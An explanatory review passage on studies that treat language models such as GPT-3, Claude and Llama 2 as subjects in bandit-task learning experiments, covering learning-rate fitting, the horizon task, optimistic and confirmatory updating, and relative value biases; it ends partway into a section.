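# Language models as subjects in psychology experiments on learning and choice

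## The tasks, the learning models and what is in dispute

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Since 2022, psychologists and computer scientists have used these models as subjects in experiments on learning and choice originally designed for people. They write the task out as text, record the model's answers, and analyse them with the statistical tools they use for human participants. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, defended this approach by arguing that ordinary benchmarks measure whether a model solves a problem, whereas psychology experiments are designed to find out how a subject solves it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*. People already use language models to simulate human respondents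 and to automate decisions made in sequence, and both uses depend on how a model responds to good and bad results.

Most of the experiments are bandit tasks, in which the subject chooses repeatedly between options ("arms") and has to learn their unknown reward probabilities or averages from the outcomes. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The standard version has two arms, and the subject sees only the reward from the one it chooses. Researchers score performance by regret, the reward missed by not choosing the best option.

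### Turning a slot machine into a prompt

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, used a prompt typical of the field. It opens with instructions to collect as much money as possible in 96 visits to four casinos, 24 to each. Every casino has two slot machines that pay either 0.5 dollars or nothing. The prompt then lists past plays, one per line (for example, "Machine B in Casino 4 delivered 0.5 dollars."), followed by a question about which of the two machines in the current casino to play. The answer line already contains the word "Machine", so the model only has to supply a letter.

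The experimenter's program reads the letter, draws a reward using that machine's hidden probability, adds a line to the list and sends the whole prompt again. By the last visit the list is 95 lines long. Nothing else carries over from one visit to the next, and the model's weights (the numbers set by training) don't change, so any improvement in the choices must come from information in the prompt. Improving at a task this way is called in-context learning.

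As precautions, Schubert and colleagues labelled the machines with random letters, left out U and I because they have meanings of their own, and shuffled the order in which the two letters appeared. The rewards are also random, so the exact sequence cannot have been in the training text. This matters because famous psychology puzzles probably were in it. Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, gave the textbook answer to a well-known card puzzle but got it wrong when they listed the same four cards in a different order.

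The text version still differs from the human experiment. Zhang and colleagues gave their models the history in JSON, a structured data format, while their human participants had clicked coloured buttons on a screen. In the original casino task, people see each outcome after the choice that produced it. The language model is given the complete record every time it chooses, so the memory limits that shape human learning may not apply to it.

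### Prediction errors and choices

The analysis nearly always starts from the Rescorla-Wagner model, which dates from 1972. It assumes that the learner keeps an expected value for each option and corrects it after every outcome. The prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t - V_t(a)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward on trial $t$ and $V_t(a)$ is the expected value of the chosen option $a$. The expected value then moves by a fraction of that error:

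$$V_{t+1}(a) = V_t(a) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The fraction $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate.

Suppose a machine pays either 0.5 dollars or nothing, its expected value starts halfway between, at 0.25, and the learning rate is 0.4. If the machine pays 0.5, the prediction error is 0.25, the update is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, and the expected value rises to 0.35. If it pays nothing on the next play, the error is −0.35, the update is −0.14, and the expected value falls to 0.21. This is below the plain average of the two outcomes, 0.25, because a constant learning rate gives recent outcomes more weight. With a learning rate of 1, only the latest outcome would count. One extension of the model allows different learning rates for better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes (asymmetric updating), and much of the later argument is about that extension.

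Expected values do not yet give choices. For that researchers add the softmax rule, which converts them into probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta V_t(a))}{\sum_k \exp(\beta V_t(k))}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options. The parameter $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which measures how reliably choices follow expected values. If one machine has an expected value of 0.35 and the other 0.25, the rule picks the better machine 52 percent of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 73 percent when it is 10 and 99 percent when it is 50. The size of $\beta$ depends on the units of reward. Counting in cents instead of dollars makes $\beta$ a hundred times smaller for the same behaviour, so comparing inverse temperatures across tasks that pay on different scales makes little sense.

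The inverse temperature, which researchers estimate from the choices, is easy to confuse with the sampling temperature, which is a setting of the language model. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the sampling temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them. Schubert and colleagues set it to zero, as did Binz and Schulz, so that the model always gave its most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues ran their models at low, default and high sampling temperatures and found only slight differences in the fitted parameters, well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

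### From a list of choices to a learning rate

A learning rate cannot be observed directly, so researchers estimate it from the recorded choices and rewards. For given values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, they compute the probability that the learning model assigns to the subject's actual choice on each trial. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and a computer searches for the parameter values that make it largest. Schubert and colleagues did this separately for every simulated run and combined the likelihood with mild prior assumptions, for instance that learning rates of exactly 0 or 1 are improbable. Zhang and colleagues used a hierarchical method that estimates the parameters of the group and its individual members together.

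A model with more parameters can always fit at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so comparing models requires some penalty for complexity. The usual one is the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = k\ln N - 2\ln \hat{L}$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of choices and $\hat{L}$ the likelihood at the best-fitting values. Lower is better. In the casino task $N$ is 96, so each extra parameter costs about 4.6 points. Imagine that a model with one learning rate and an inverse temperature reaches a log-likelihood of −40, and that a version with two learning rates reaches −36. Their scores are 89.1 and 85.7, and the more complex model wins in spite of its penalty. Schubert and colleagues turn such scores into approximate probabilities, on the assumption that the candidates were equally plausible beforehand. The two-rate model would get about 0.85.

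That 0.85 only ranks the models the researcher thought to include. If none of them describes what the subject does, one will still rank first and its parameters will still have values. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues treat fitting as a "projection" of behaviour onto a set of interpretable parameters, without assuming that the subject thinks in those terms. They checked this idea by fitting their models of human choice to data from standard bandit algorithms. Much of the result made sense. Algorithms that explore more randomly had lower inverse temperatures, and one that seeks out uncertain options had a large fitted bonus for uncertainty. But the fits also showed every algorithm tending to repeat its last choice, although none has that tendency built in. The algorithms repeat a choice because the option that looks best usually still looks best one trial later. A fitted parameter can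 therefore summarise behaviour fairly well but mislead researchers about what produced it.

### Exploiting and exploring

To do well at a bandit task, a subject has to both use what it knows (exploitation) and find out more (exploration), but a trial used for one can't be used for the other. The greedy rule only exploits, always choosing the option with the best average reward so far. If the better option happens to lose the first time it is tried and the worse one wins, a greedy subject may never try the better one again.

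Two standard algorithms avoid this trap. Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the option is tried more often. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each option's true average, draws one value at random from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes has the highest draw.

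Psychologists distinguish roughly two kinds of exploration in people. Directed exploration means choosing an option because it is uncertain and therefore informative. Random exploration is variability in choice that leads people to try options regardless of how uncertain they are. In a softmax rule, the inverse temperature represents random exploration, with lower values meaning more of it. To model directed exploration, researchers add an uncertainty bonus to each option's expected value before computing the choice probabilities.

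Ordinary bandit data make it hard to tell curiosity from mistakes. Subjects prefer machines that have paid well, so the machine they know least about is usually also the one that looks worse. A subject who picks it could be curious about it or could have made a mistake.

### The horizon task

Robert Wilson and colleagues designed the "horizon task" to separate directed from random exploration, and reported it in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) clearly explains how the task works. A participant plays many short games, each with two new slot machines whose average payouts stay the same throughout the game. In the first four trials of a game, the participant must play the machine that the experimenter indicates. The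 participant plays each machine twice in the equal-information condition, and one machine once and the other three times in the unequal-information condition. The participant then makes either one or six free choices, and knows how many there will be. The horizon is the number of free choices left.

Suppose the left machine has paid 51, 55 and 56 points, and the right machine has been played once and paid 50. With one choice remaining, the left machine is the sensible pick. With six remaining, trying the right machine will probably earn a few points less now, but if it turns out to be better, the participant can play it five more times. A participant who picks the less familiar machine more often when the horizon is long is exploring in a directed way, whereas one who picks it equally often at both horizons may just like unfamiliar machines.

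In the equal-information condition, neither machine is more informative, so choosing the one with the lower average cannot be a search for information, and Wang and Wilson treat such choices as noise. Random exploration is how much more often participants make these choices when the horizon is long. Both measures use only the first free choice, because after that the participant's own decisions determine what they have learned about each machine, and reward and information are confounded again.

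There is also a version of the analysis with fitted parameters. The difference in value between the right and the left machine is

$$\Delta Q = \Delta R + A\,\Delta I + b + n$$

where $\Delta R$ is the difference in average observed reward, $\Delta I$ marks which machine is the more informative (it is zero under equal information), $b$ is a preference for one side of the screen and $n$ is random noise. The participant chooses right when the total is positive. Directed exploration appears as a rise in $A$, the information bonus, from the short horizon to the long one, and random exploration as a rise in the spread of $n$.

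People do both. Wilson and colleagues found this in 2014, Wang and Wilson found it again in 65 participants, and Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, confirmed it in pooled data from 1,392. The "noise" could still be some orderly process that the equation leaves out, so Luo and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network to predict the choices. The simple equation predicted about 81 percent of first free choices at the short horizon and 73 percent at the long one. The networks, trained like the equation on everyone's choices pooled together, did no better at either horizon. Wang and Wilson showed people the same game twice without telling them, and could attribute at least 14 percent of the variability to the game itself, which leaves up to 86 percent that may be truly random. By contrast, a language model at sampling temperature zero should give the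 same letter whenever it gets the same prompt, so whatever the equation treats as noise must be a response to something in the prompt.

### GPT-3 plays the horizon task

Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 the horizon task as a text story about a casino. They used Davinci, the largest version available, at sampling temperature zero, and ran 3,200 games, as many as ten human participants would play. The result is dated, since GPT-3 is now several generations old, but it shaped much of the later research.

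GPT-3 scored better than the human participants, with a mean regret of 2.72 against their 3.24. The two were indistinguishable at the short horizon. GPT-3's advantage came from the start of the long games, where people gave up some reward to explore the options. People improved more as the game went on and were slightly ahead by the last choice, though the difference was not statistically significant.

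GPT-3 reached that result differently from people. When one machine was less familiar, a longer horizon did not make GPT-3 more likely to try it (the estimated effect was −0.15, with an uncertainty of 0.27), so it showed no sign of directed exploration. When the machines were equally familiar, its choices were no noisier at the long horizon than at the short one. Binz and Schulz nonetheless credited GPT-3 with "at least a rudimentary form of random exploration", because its choices followed the difference in reward. This seems generous, since following rewards shows sensitivity to value, which a pure exploiter also has. If random exploration means that choices become noisier as the horizon lengthens, as it does for Wang and Wilson, GPT-3 showed none.

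In the preprint, which has the same title, Binz and Schulz (2022) also reported that under unequal information GPT-3 strongly preferred the machine shown three times, even without a reason to. They suspected that its training was partly responsible: in ordinary text, a phrase that has just occurred is likely to occur again, so a system trained to predict text will tend to repeat "Option F" if that phrase has already appeared repeatedly. People also tend to repeat themselves, but in this task other processes seem to override that tendency.

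For the published version, Binz and Schulz checked the effect of wording by writing twelve variants of the prompt, which combined two cover stories (a casino or an investment fund), three currencies and two sets of labels for the options. GPT-3 beat the human participants under eleven of the twelve, and it did not explore more when the horizon was longer under any of them. But its preference for the more familiar option grew when the cover story was an investment fund and the options kept the labels F and J. Binz and Schulz offered the charitable explanation that caution is fitting when money is invested. They also asked, but could not settle, whether a system trained on the writing of many people should count as one participant or as many.

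### Four readings of the evidence

Later experiments brought newer models and more human data, and researchers have drawn four different conclusions from them.

The simplest explanation is that language models learn from outcomes as people do. If so, a model should reproduce the human results in every condition, including those where a human bias reverses or disappears. It should also explore more when more choices remain, which GPT-3 did not do. A match on a single fitted parameter would be weak evidence, because different procedures can easily produce the same number.

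Others accept that language models seem to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones but doubt that this is a bias. It may be a sensible strategy, a view Schubert and colleagues lean towards. If so, a system trained only to earn as much as possible in such tasks should develop the same asymmetry, and its size should depend on the rewards on offer. The asymmetry may also be an artefact of the fitting, because a subject who stays with a machine after a loss out of habit makes the same choices as one who learned little from the loss. If habit is the explanation, the asymmetry should shrink or vanish once the fitted learning model includes a term for it.

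A more deflationary reading is that models follow a greedy rule, or something close to it. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran 35 language models through seven psychology experiments. Of the seven well-known models they discuss in detail, nearly all, including GPT-4, beat people on the horizon task while exploring very little. A greedy chooser should ignore the horizon and how often it has seen each option. It should score well when early outcomes are a good guide and get stuck when the best option starts badly. GPT-3 does not fit a purely greedy rule, because it prefers the machine with more entries in the list, and averages alone give no reason for that preference.

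The last possibility is that the prompt determines the strategy and the language model has no single way of learning. If so, changing the story, the labels or the layout of past outcomes should shift the fitted parameters even when the rewards are identical, perhaps by more than switching to another language model would. People respond to framing too, so the best evidence would come from changes that should make no difference. In one such case, Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 earned significantly more when they called the options 1 and 2 instead of F and J.

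## The case for human-like learning: more weight on good outcomes than bad

The main evidence that language models learn as people do is asymmetric updating. In bandit tasks, many people learn more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. Schubert and colleagues adapted the designs of two human studies into three text experiments and found a similar asymmetry in a language model. The asymmetry also reversed in some conditions and disappeared in others, roughly as it does in people, which is stronger evidence than a match on a single number.

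To measure it, researchers give the Rescorla-Wagner model two learning rates instead of one:

$$V_{t+1}(a) = V_t(a) + \begin{cases} \alpha^{+}\,\delta_t & \text{if } \delta_t > 0 \\ \alpha^{-}\,\delta_t & \text{if } \delta_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

The rate $\alpha^+$ applies when the prediction error $\delta_t$ is positive, and $\alpha^-$ when it is negative. If the two rates are equal, the model is the same as the ordinary one. If $\alpha^+$ is larger, a win raises an option's expected value by more than a comparable disappointment lowers it, and the learner comes to expect too much. Psychologists call such a learner optimistic.

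### The human experiments

In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (2017), Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues had people choose between abstract symbols. The symbols came in four fixed pairs, each shown 24 times. Each symbol had either a 25 or a 75 percent chance of winning, and the four pairs covered every combination of the two. In the first experiment, 50 people in a brain scanner won either 0.50 euros or nothing on each choice. Their average learning rates were 0.36 for positive prediction errors and 0.22 for negative ones. In the second experiment, with 35 people, the bad outcome was a loss of 0.50 euros, and the rates were 0.45 and 0.18. Losing money instead of winning nothing did not make people give more weight to bad outcomes.

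The averages combine two groups that learned differently. For 25 of the 50 people in the first experiment, the simpler model with one learning rate was better by the Bayesian information criterion. When Lefebvre and colleagues fitted two rates to these people anyway, the rates were nearly equal (0.45 and 0.41). The other 25 had rates of 0.27 for good outcomes and 0.04 for bad ones, which they almost ignored. On pairs with a better and a worse symbol, the two groups chose the better one about equally often, 74 and 78 percent of the time.

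The groups differed on the pair in which both symbols won only 25 percent of the time. The optimistic group tended to settle on one of the two symbols and chose it 73 percent of the time, against 62 percent in the other group. For the optimistic group, simulations with a single learning rate predicted only 59 percent, while simulations with two rates predicted 69 percent. The raw choices therefore give the asymmetry some support apart from the fitted parameters. Brain scans also supported it, since activity in the brain's reward regions followed prediction errors more strongly in the optimistic group.

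Lefebvre and colleagues could not say why people learn this way. When the symbol a person has picked does better than expected, the outcome is pleasant, but it also confirms the choice. Researchers can separate the two explanations by also showing the result of the option the person did not pick. Someone who gives more weight to good outcomes should learn more from that option's wins, whereas someone who favours outcomes that support their choice should learn more from its losses. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) found in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* that people learn more from the losses. In this literature, confirmation bias means learning more from outcomes that support one's choice than from outcomes that count against it.

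Chambon, Théro and colleagues (2020), in *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices*, then tested whether people give good outcomes more weight only when the choice is their own. They ran four experiments with about a hundred people, according to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris. On some trials the computer dictated which symbol to pick, and the participant only pressed the key. After these forced choices, people gave good and bad outcomes equal weight. They also learned more slowly from forced choices, according to Scientific American's *We Learn Faster When We Aren’t Told What Choices to Make*. After free choices, the bias appeared whether rewards were scarce or plentiful, and Stefano Palminteri, one of the researchers, told the magazine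 that it "seems to be hardwired".

Not all human studies have found this asymmetry. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022) conclude in their review, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, that learning rates generally show it across contexts and species. But *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* reports no consensus in the field on its direction. Lefebvre and colleagues mention one earlier study that found the opposite, and suggest this may be because it used Pavlovian conditioning, in which outcomes don't depend on what the participant does. The human pattern that a language model might match is therefore a tendency in a certain kind of task, and only half of the participants in the first experiment clearly showed it.

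### Claude in four casinos

For their first task, Schubert and colleagues kept the design of Lefebvre and colleagues but replaced the pairs of symbols with casinos and the symbols with slot machines. They ran the prompt with four casinos and 96 visits 50 times on Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, at sampling temperature zero. Regret fell from 0.09 on the first visit to a casino to 0.05 on the last, an improvement similar to people's. The model with two learning rates received an average probability of 0.93 against the model with one. The fitted rates were 0.87 for positive prediction errors and 0.10 for negative ones.

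Those figures come from the preprint. In the published version, Schubert and colleagues identify the model as Claude-1.2 and give rates of 0.86 and 0.08. The regret figures and their test statistics are identical in both versions, so the new rates probably come from refitting the same choices.

At temperature zero, runs differ mainly because the experimenters' program draws new rewards, new letters and a new order of casinos for each one. The spread across the 50 runs therefore measures how stable one model's behaviour is. It can't be compared with the spread across 50 people, only some of whom are optimistic learners.

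Suppose a learner expects 0.25 dollars from a machine that pays either 0.50 or nothing. If the machine pays 0.50, the prediction error is 0.25, the update is 0.87 × 0.25 = 0.22, and the expected value rises to 0.47. If the next play pays nothing, the error is −0.47, nearly twice as large, but the update is only 0.10 × −0.47 = −0.05, so the expected value falls to about 0.42. The average payoff of the two plays is 0.25, and a learner with a single rate of 0.4 would have ended at 0.21. For the learner with two rates, it would take six losses in a row after the win to bring the expected value back below 0.25.

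The same rates determine what the learner will expect in the long run. Suppose a machine pays $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. Its expected value keeps moving, but on average it settles at the level $V^*$ where the upward and downward updates balance:

$$p\,\alpha^{+}(R - V^*) = (1-p)\,\alpha^{-}\,V^*$$

Solving for $V^*$ gives

$$V^* = R\,\frac{p\,\alpha^{+}}{p\,\alpha^{+} + (1-p)\,\alpha^{-}}$$

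With equal rates this reduces to $pR$, the true average. With rates of 0.87 and 0.10, the learner's estimate settles at about 0.37 dollars instead of 0.125 for a machine that wins 25 percent of the time, and at about 0.48 instead of 0.375 for one that wins 75 percent of the time. The learner overestimates both machines, but the worse one by more, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.11. At an inverse temperature of 10, for example, a gap of 0.25 would lead the learner to pick the better machine 92 percent of the time, and a gap of 0.11 only 75 percent.

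The formula also allows a rough comparison with people, because Lefebvre and colleagues' first experiment used the same probabilities and the same payoffs, in euros.

| Learner | $\alpha^+$ | $\alpha^-$ | Value of a 25% machine | Value of a 75% machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | – | – | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| All 50 people | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| The 25 optimistic people | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
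| Claude v1.3 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Claude is much more lopsided than the average person, as Schubert and colleagues point out. I would call its learning human-like only in the direction of the bias. Its long-run values are close to those of the optimistic half of the participants, but those participants moved only about a quarter of the way towards the payoff after a win, so they needed several wins to become confident. Claude's rate is 0.87, so a single win lifts a machine's value to at least 0.43 no matter how badly the machine has done before. Each loss then reduces that value by a tenth, so the value depends almost entirely on the number of losses since the last win.

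Schubert and colleagues report regret and fitted learning rates, but not how often Claude settled on one of two equally good machines. That would be a useful check, because the same measure identified the optimistic participants without any fitting. The result also depends on a prompt that the researchers adjusted until it worked. In an appendix to the published version, they name the gambling story and the random letters as crucial for getting Claude above chance on all the tasks. They also excluded the letters X, Y and Z because Claude tended to avoid them.

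### The machine not chosen

The second task follows Chambon and colleagues. Claude played 16 casinos, each in a separate prompt with 40 visits, and every play won or lost one point. In half of the casinos, one machine won 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. In the other half, the rates were 40 and 10 percent. In half of the casinos, Claude also saw what it would have earned on the other machine, in lines such as "On Machine E you would have earned -1.0 point." Schubert and colleagues explained in the prompt that these points would not count. They ran the whole task 24 times.

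Claude used the extra information, with a final regret of 0.02 in the casinos that revealed both outcomes and 0.07 in the others. Schubert and colleagues then fitted four learning rates, one for each combination of chosen or unchosen machine and positive or negative prediction error. Claude again learned more from positive errors for the chosen machine, but it learned more from negative errors for the unchosen machine, as people do.

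This pattern suggests a simpler model with only two rates. A confirmatory rate $\alpha_C$ applies when the chosen machine does better than expected or the unchosen machine does worse, and a disconfirmatory rate $\alpha_D$ applies in the two opposite cases. If $c$ is the chosen machine and $u$ the unchosen one, and each has its own prediction error, the updates are:

$$\Delta V(c) = \begin{cases} \alpha_C\,\delta_c & \text{if } \delta_c > 0 \\ \alpha_D\,\delta_c & \text{if } \delta_c < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \Delta V(u) = \begin{cases} \alpha_D\,\delta_u & \text{if } \delta_u > 0 \\ \alpha_C\,\delta_u & \text{if } \delta_u < 0 \end{cases}$$

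The comparison favored the simpler model, with an average probability of 0.92 against the version with four rates. The reversal rules out the most obvious explanation for the first task's results, that Claude gives more weight to wins wherever they appear in the list. A win on the unchosen machine is also a positive number in the prompt, but Claude gave it less weight.

People show the same bias in the rich and poor casinos, and Palminteri's remark about hardwiring is based on that. Schubert and colleagues report only one set of rates for the two casinos combined, so we can't tell from those rates whether Claude does the same.

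### When someone else plays

The third task is a text version of the forced choices. Six casinos had 40 visits each, and Claude chose freely on every visit. Another six had 80 visits each, but on half of those another player used the machines instead. The prompt reported these visits in lines such as "On visit 1 someone else played Machine H and received 1.0 point". The other player used both machines equally often, to avoid steering Claude towards either, and the points did not count towards Claude's total. The task was again run 24 times.

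Claude's final regret was 0.07 in the casinos with free choices only and 0.02 in the mixed ones, where it also saw another player's results. People in the original experiment had ended the mixed casinos at 0.07. Schubert and colleagues compared two learning models on the mixed casinos. Both had separate rates for positive and negative errors after free choices, but one added two rates for the other player's results and the other added one. The model that added one rate did better, with an average probability of 0.77. After its own choices, Claude still learned more from positive errors than from negative ones, with rates of 0.35 and 0.08.

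A probability of 0.77 is decent support, but considerably weaker than in the first two tasks. Because the Bayesian information criterion penalises the extra parameter, the result shows only that Schubert and colleagues found too little evidence of asymmetry to justify that parameter when someone else was playing, not that Claude weighed the two kinds of outcome exactly equally.

The text version also changes more than the human experiment did. Chambon and colleagues' participants pressed the key themselves, and only the decision came from the computer. In the prompt, another person both decides and plays. The verb also changes, from "earned" for "you" to "received" for "someone else". The asymmetry could disappear because of something like a sense of agency, or because the model responds to who is named as the player and whose points count. A prompt in which "you" played a machine on instruction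 would be closer to the original experiment and could help distinguish these explanations.

### Other models

For the published version, Schubert and colleagues repeated the first task on seven more models: Claude-2.1, Claude-3 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4 and four versions of Meta's Llama 2. All seven learned significantly more from positive prediction errors than from negative ones. They also gave the original Claude model six variants of the task, with two, three or four machines per casino and two other pairs of payoffs, and the asymmetry persisted in all of them. They ran the second and third tasks only on the original model, so their evidence for the reversal and the disappearance comes from one model.

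Schubert and colleagues tested Llama 2 at two sizes, 7 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. The base versions were trained only to predict text, while the chat versions also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers shape the model's behaviour. The base versions already showed the asymmetry, so human ratings cannot be its only source. In a regression on the four versions, RLHF widened the difference between the two learning rates by 0.21, and every additional billion parameters narrowed it by 0.0043, or about 0.27 between the small and the large size. Schubert and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other families of models.

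*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) gives separate evidence of confirmation bias. The study mainly examined whether language models judge rewards by comparison, but its learning models also had separate learning rates for confirming and disconfirming outcomes. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the large chat version of Llama 2 and Mixtral on five bandit tasks from earlier human studies. After each choice, the prompt listed the outcomes of all the machines on offer. With the standard prompt, the learning rates averaged 0.48 for confirming outcomes and 0.17 for disconfirming ones. The rates were almost the same (0.51 and 0.18) with a second prompt that spelled out how the outcomes compared.

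An example with the standard rates shows how this protects an early choice. Two machines start with an expected value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner picks the first, which pays 1, while the second would have paid 0. Both outcomes confirm the choice, so the larger rate applies and the values move to 0.74 and 0.26. The learner picks the first machine again, but this time it pays 0 and the second would have paid 1. Both outcomes count against the choice, so the smaller rate applies and the values only move back to 0.61 and 0.39. Each machine has one good and one bad result, but the learner still clearly prefers the one it picked first. With a single learning rate, it would slightly prefer the second, whose good result is more recent.

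Hayes and colleagues' estimates are firmer in one respect, because their learning models allowed for a preference for whichever machine the prompt named first. At its average strength, that preference would lead a language model to pick the first of two equally valued machines 76 percent of the time. But the evidence is less independent than it looks, because GPT-4 and the large Llama 2 chat model appear in both studies and Palminteri is also an author of the human studies. Hayes and colleagues also pooled 30 runs for each estimate and took the rates from their most complex learning model, whether or not it fitted a given task best.

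The fitted rates describe older models choosing without written reasoning. All the language models in these two studies date from early 2024 or before, so they are several generations old. Schubert and colleagues' prompt left only a letter to fill in, and Hayes and colleagues told the models not to explain their choices.

### From fitted rates to a way of learning

Schubert and colleagues used highly controlled casino tasks, and they leave it to later work to establish whether the same asymmetries appear in more natural settings. They also trained small networks from scratch to earn reward in these tasks and found the same asymmetries, so they doubt that "bias" is the right word. They could not tell whether language models keep the asymmetry when it reduces their reward, as people sometimes do.

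Schubert and colleagues' main reservation is that another process, such as a habit of repeating choices, could have produced the pattern. They defend their reading by noting that no human experiment had yet confirmed such an alternative.

They also propose a direct test. If a language model contains units that track negative prediction errors from one trial to the next, researchers could disable them and see whether the model becomes more optimistic. They could also swap the activity of these units with that of units tracking positive errors, which should make the model pessimistic. Outside researchers could try this with Llama 2 but not with Claude, because Anthropic has not published Claude's weights.

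## The case for human-like learning: rewards judged by comparison

People judge a reward partly by comparing it with whatever else was on offer, which a simple learning model does not do. This can produce a relative value bias, in which people prefer an option because it beat its earlier alternatives, even when another option pays more. William Hayes, Nicolas Yax and Stefano Palminteri found this bias in language models in two studies, but its size depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

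### Relative value in people and animals

Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, illustrate the bias with wine. Someone who usually eats in mediocre restaurants may know a middling wine as the best on a poor list. In a new restaurant, they may choose it over a better wine that they have only tried alongside other very good ones. In one of the experiments, 21 people learned about two pairs of symbols. The symbols in one pair won 60 and 10 percent of the time, and those in the other won 80 and 70 percent. When people first had to choose between the 60 and 80 percent symbols, they tended to pick the 60 percent one.

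Most experiments on relative value have the same two parts. In the learning phase, the options always appear in the same pairs, and the subject sees the outcomes. In the transfer test, the experimenter recombines the options into new pairs and usually stops showing outcomes, so the subject has to rely on earlier learning. The learning phase can't reveal the bias, because the option with the higher reward in a fixed pair also has the higher relative value. The transfer test can reveal it when the subject chooses between an option that was the better one in its old pair and an option that has a higher reward but was the worse one in its old pair.

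Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, found a large effect of comparison in 60 people. One symbol won 10 cents three times out of four, an average of 7.5 cents per play, and was the better of its pair. Another won a euro one time in four, an average of 25 cents, and was the worse of its pair. Yet in the transfer test, people chose the first symbol 71 percent of the times it appeared and the second only 41 percent.

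Touchard and Hayes (2025), in *Can Visual Fixations Explain Context-Dependent Reinforcement Learning?*, had 50 students learn about eight symbols worth 15 to 36 points on average. They chose correctly 86 percent of the time on the pairs they had practised, but only 39 percent on the conflicting pairs, which is worse than guessing.

Animals show related effects. Klein and colleagues cite an experiment in which honeybees were more likely to abandon a 20 percent sugar solution if they had learned to expect a 50 percent one. In *Partial adaptation to the value range*, Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) recorded neurons in two rhesus monkeys and found that the neurons' coding of value partly adjusts to the range of rewards on offer.

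### Eight slot machines in a prompt

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) adapted a human experiment from *Reinforcement learning in and out of context* (Hayes and Wedell, 2022). Eight slot machines had average payouts from 15 to 36 dollars, in steps of 3, and single payouts varied by about a dollar. The machines came in four fixed pairs: 15 and 18 dollars, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36. Each pair came up five times, and the prompt listed what both machines had paid in every round. The model then chose once from each of the 28 possible pairs, with the record of all 20 rounds still in the prompt.

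By the fifth round, GPT-4 Turbo was picking the better machine of a pair 99 percent of the time and Llama-2-70B 82 percent. Hayes and colleagues dropped two models that had learned less. They ran the task 30 times in each of five versions. The first was plain. In the second, the model had to rate its feelings about both machines before choosing, and in the third it had to estimate how much money each would pay. The fourth included explicit comparisons in the record, for example that a machine's payout "is 4 dollars more than" the other's. The fifth listed every payout on its own line and left out the round numbers.

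Six of the 28 pairs matched a machine that had been the better of its earlier pair with a higher-paying machine that had been the worse of its own. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to the higher-paying machine, grouped by how much more it paid.

| Version | GPT-4 Turbo, $3 | $9 | $15 | Llama-2-70B, $3 | $9 | $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14 | 68 | 90 | 50 | 60 | 87 |
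| Feelings rated first | 26 | 69 | 100 | 60 | 77 | 100 |
| Payoffs estimated first | 92 | 95 | 100 | 84 | 97 | 97 |
| Comparisons spelled out | 3 | 22 | 63 | 13 | 17 | 20 |
| Payouts on separate lines | 82 | 100 | 100 | 49 | 70 | 87 |

In the plain version, GPT-4 Turbo usually chose the worse machine when the difference was 3 dollars, although it could have calculated both averages from the prompt. Across all six pairs, it chose the better machine 45 percent of the time, not far from the 39 percent of Touchard and Hayes's students, who had noisier payouts and no record to consult. Llama-2-70B chose the better machine 59 percent of the time, and its bias in the plain version was not statistically significant.

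The bias disappeared in both models when they estimated payoffs first. A similar instruction reduced but did not remove the bias in Hayes and Wedell's human participants. Having the models rate their feelings changed little, and their ratings also followed the relative pattern, with higher scores for machines that had been the better of their pair.

Habit could also explain the bias in human experiments, since people choose the better option of each pair more often and might simply keep choosing it. Klein and colleagues tested this in two of their experiments and found that how often people had chosen an option did not explain the bias. Habit is also an unlikely explanation for the model's choices in the eight-machine prompts, because the prompts listed what both machines had paid but not which one the model had chosen, and every question was a separate interaction.

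### Five tasks and two prompts

The larger study is *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025), published in *Open Mind*. It is the final version of the preprint that also reported confirmation bias, and it uses the same four language models and five tasks. Each model completed each task 30 times with the standard prompt and 30 times with the comparison prompt, which spelled out how the payouts compared. All 1,200 runs used a sampling temperature of zero.

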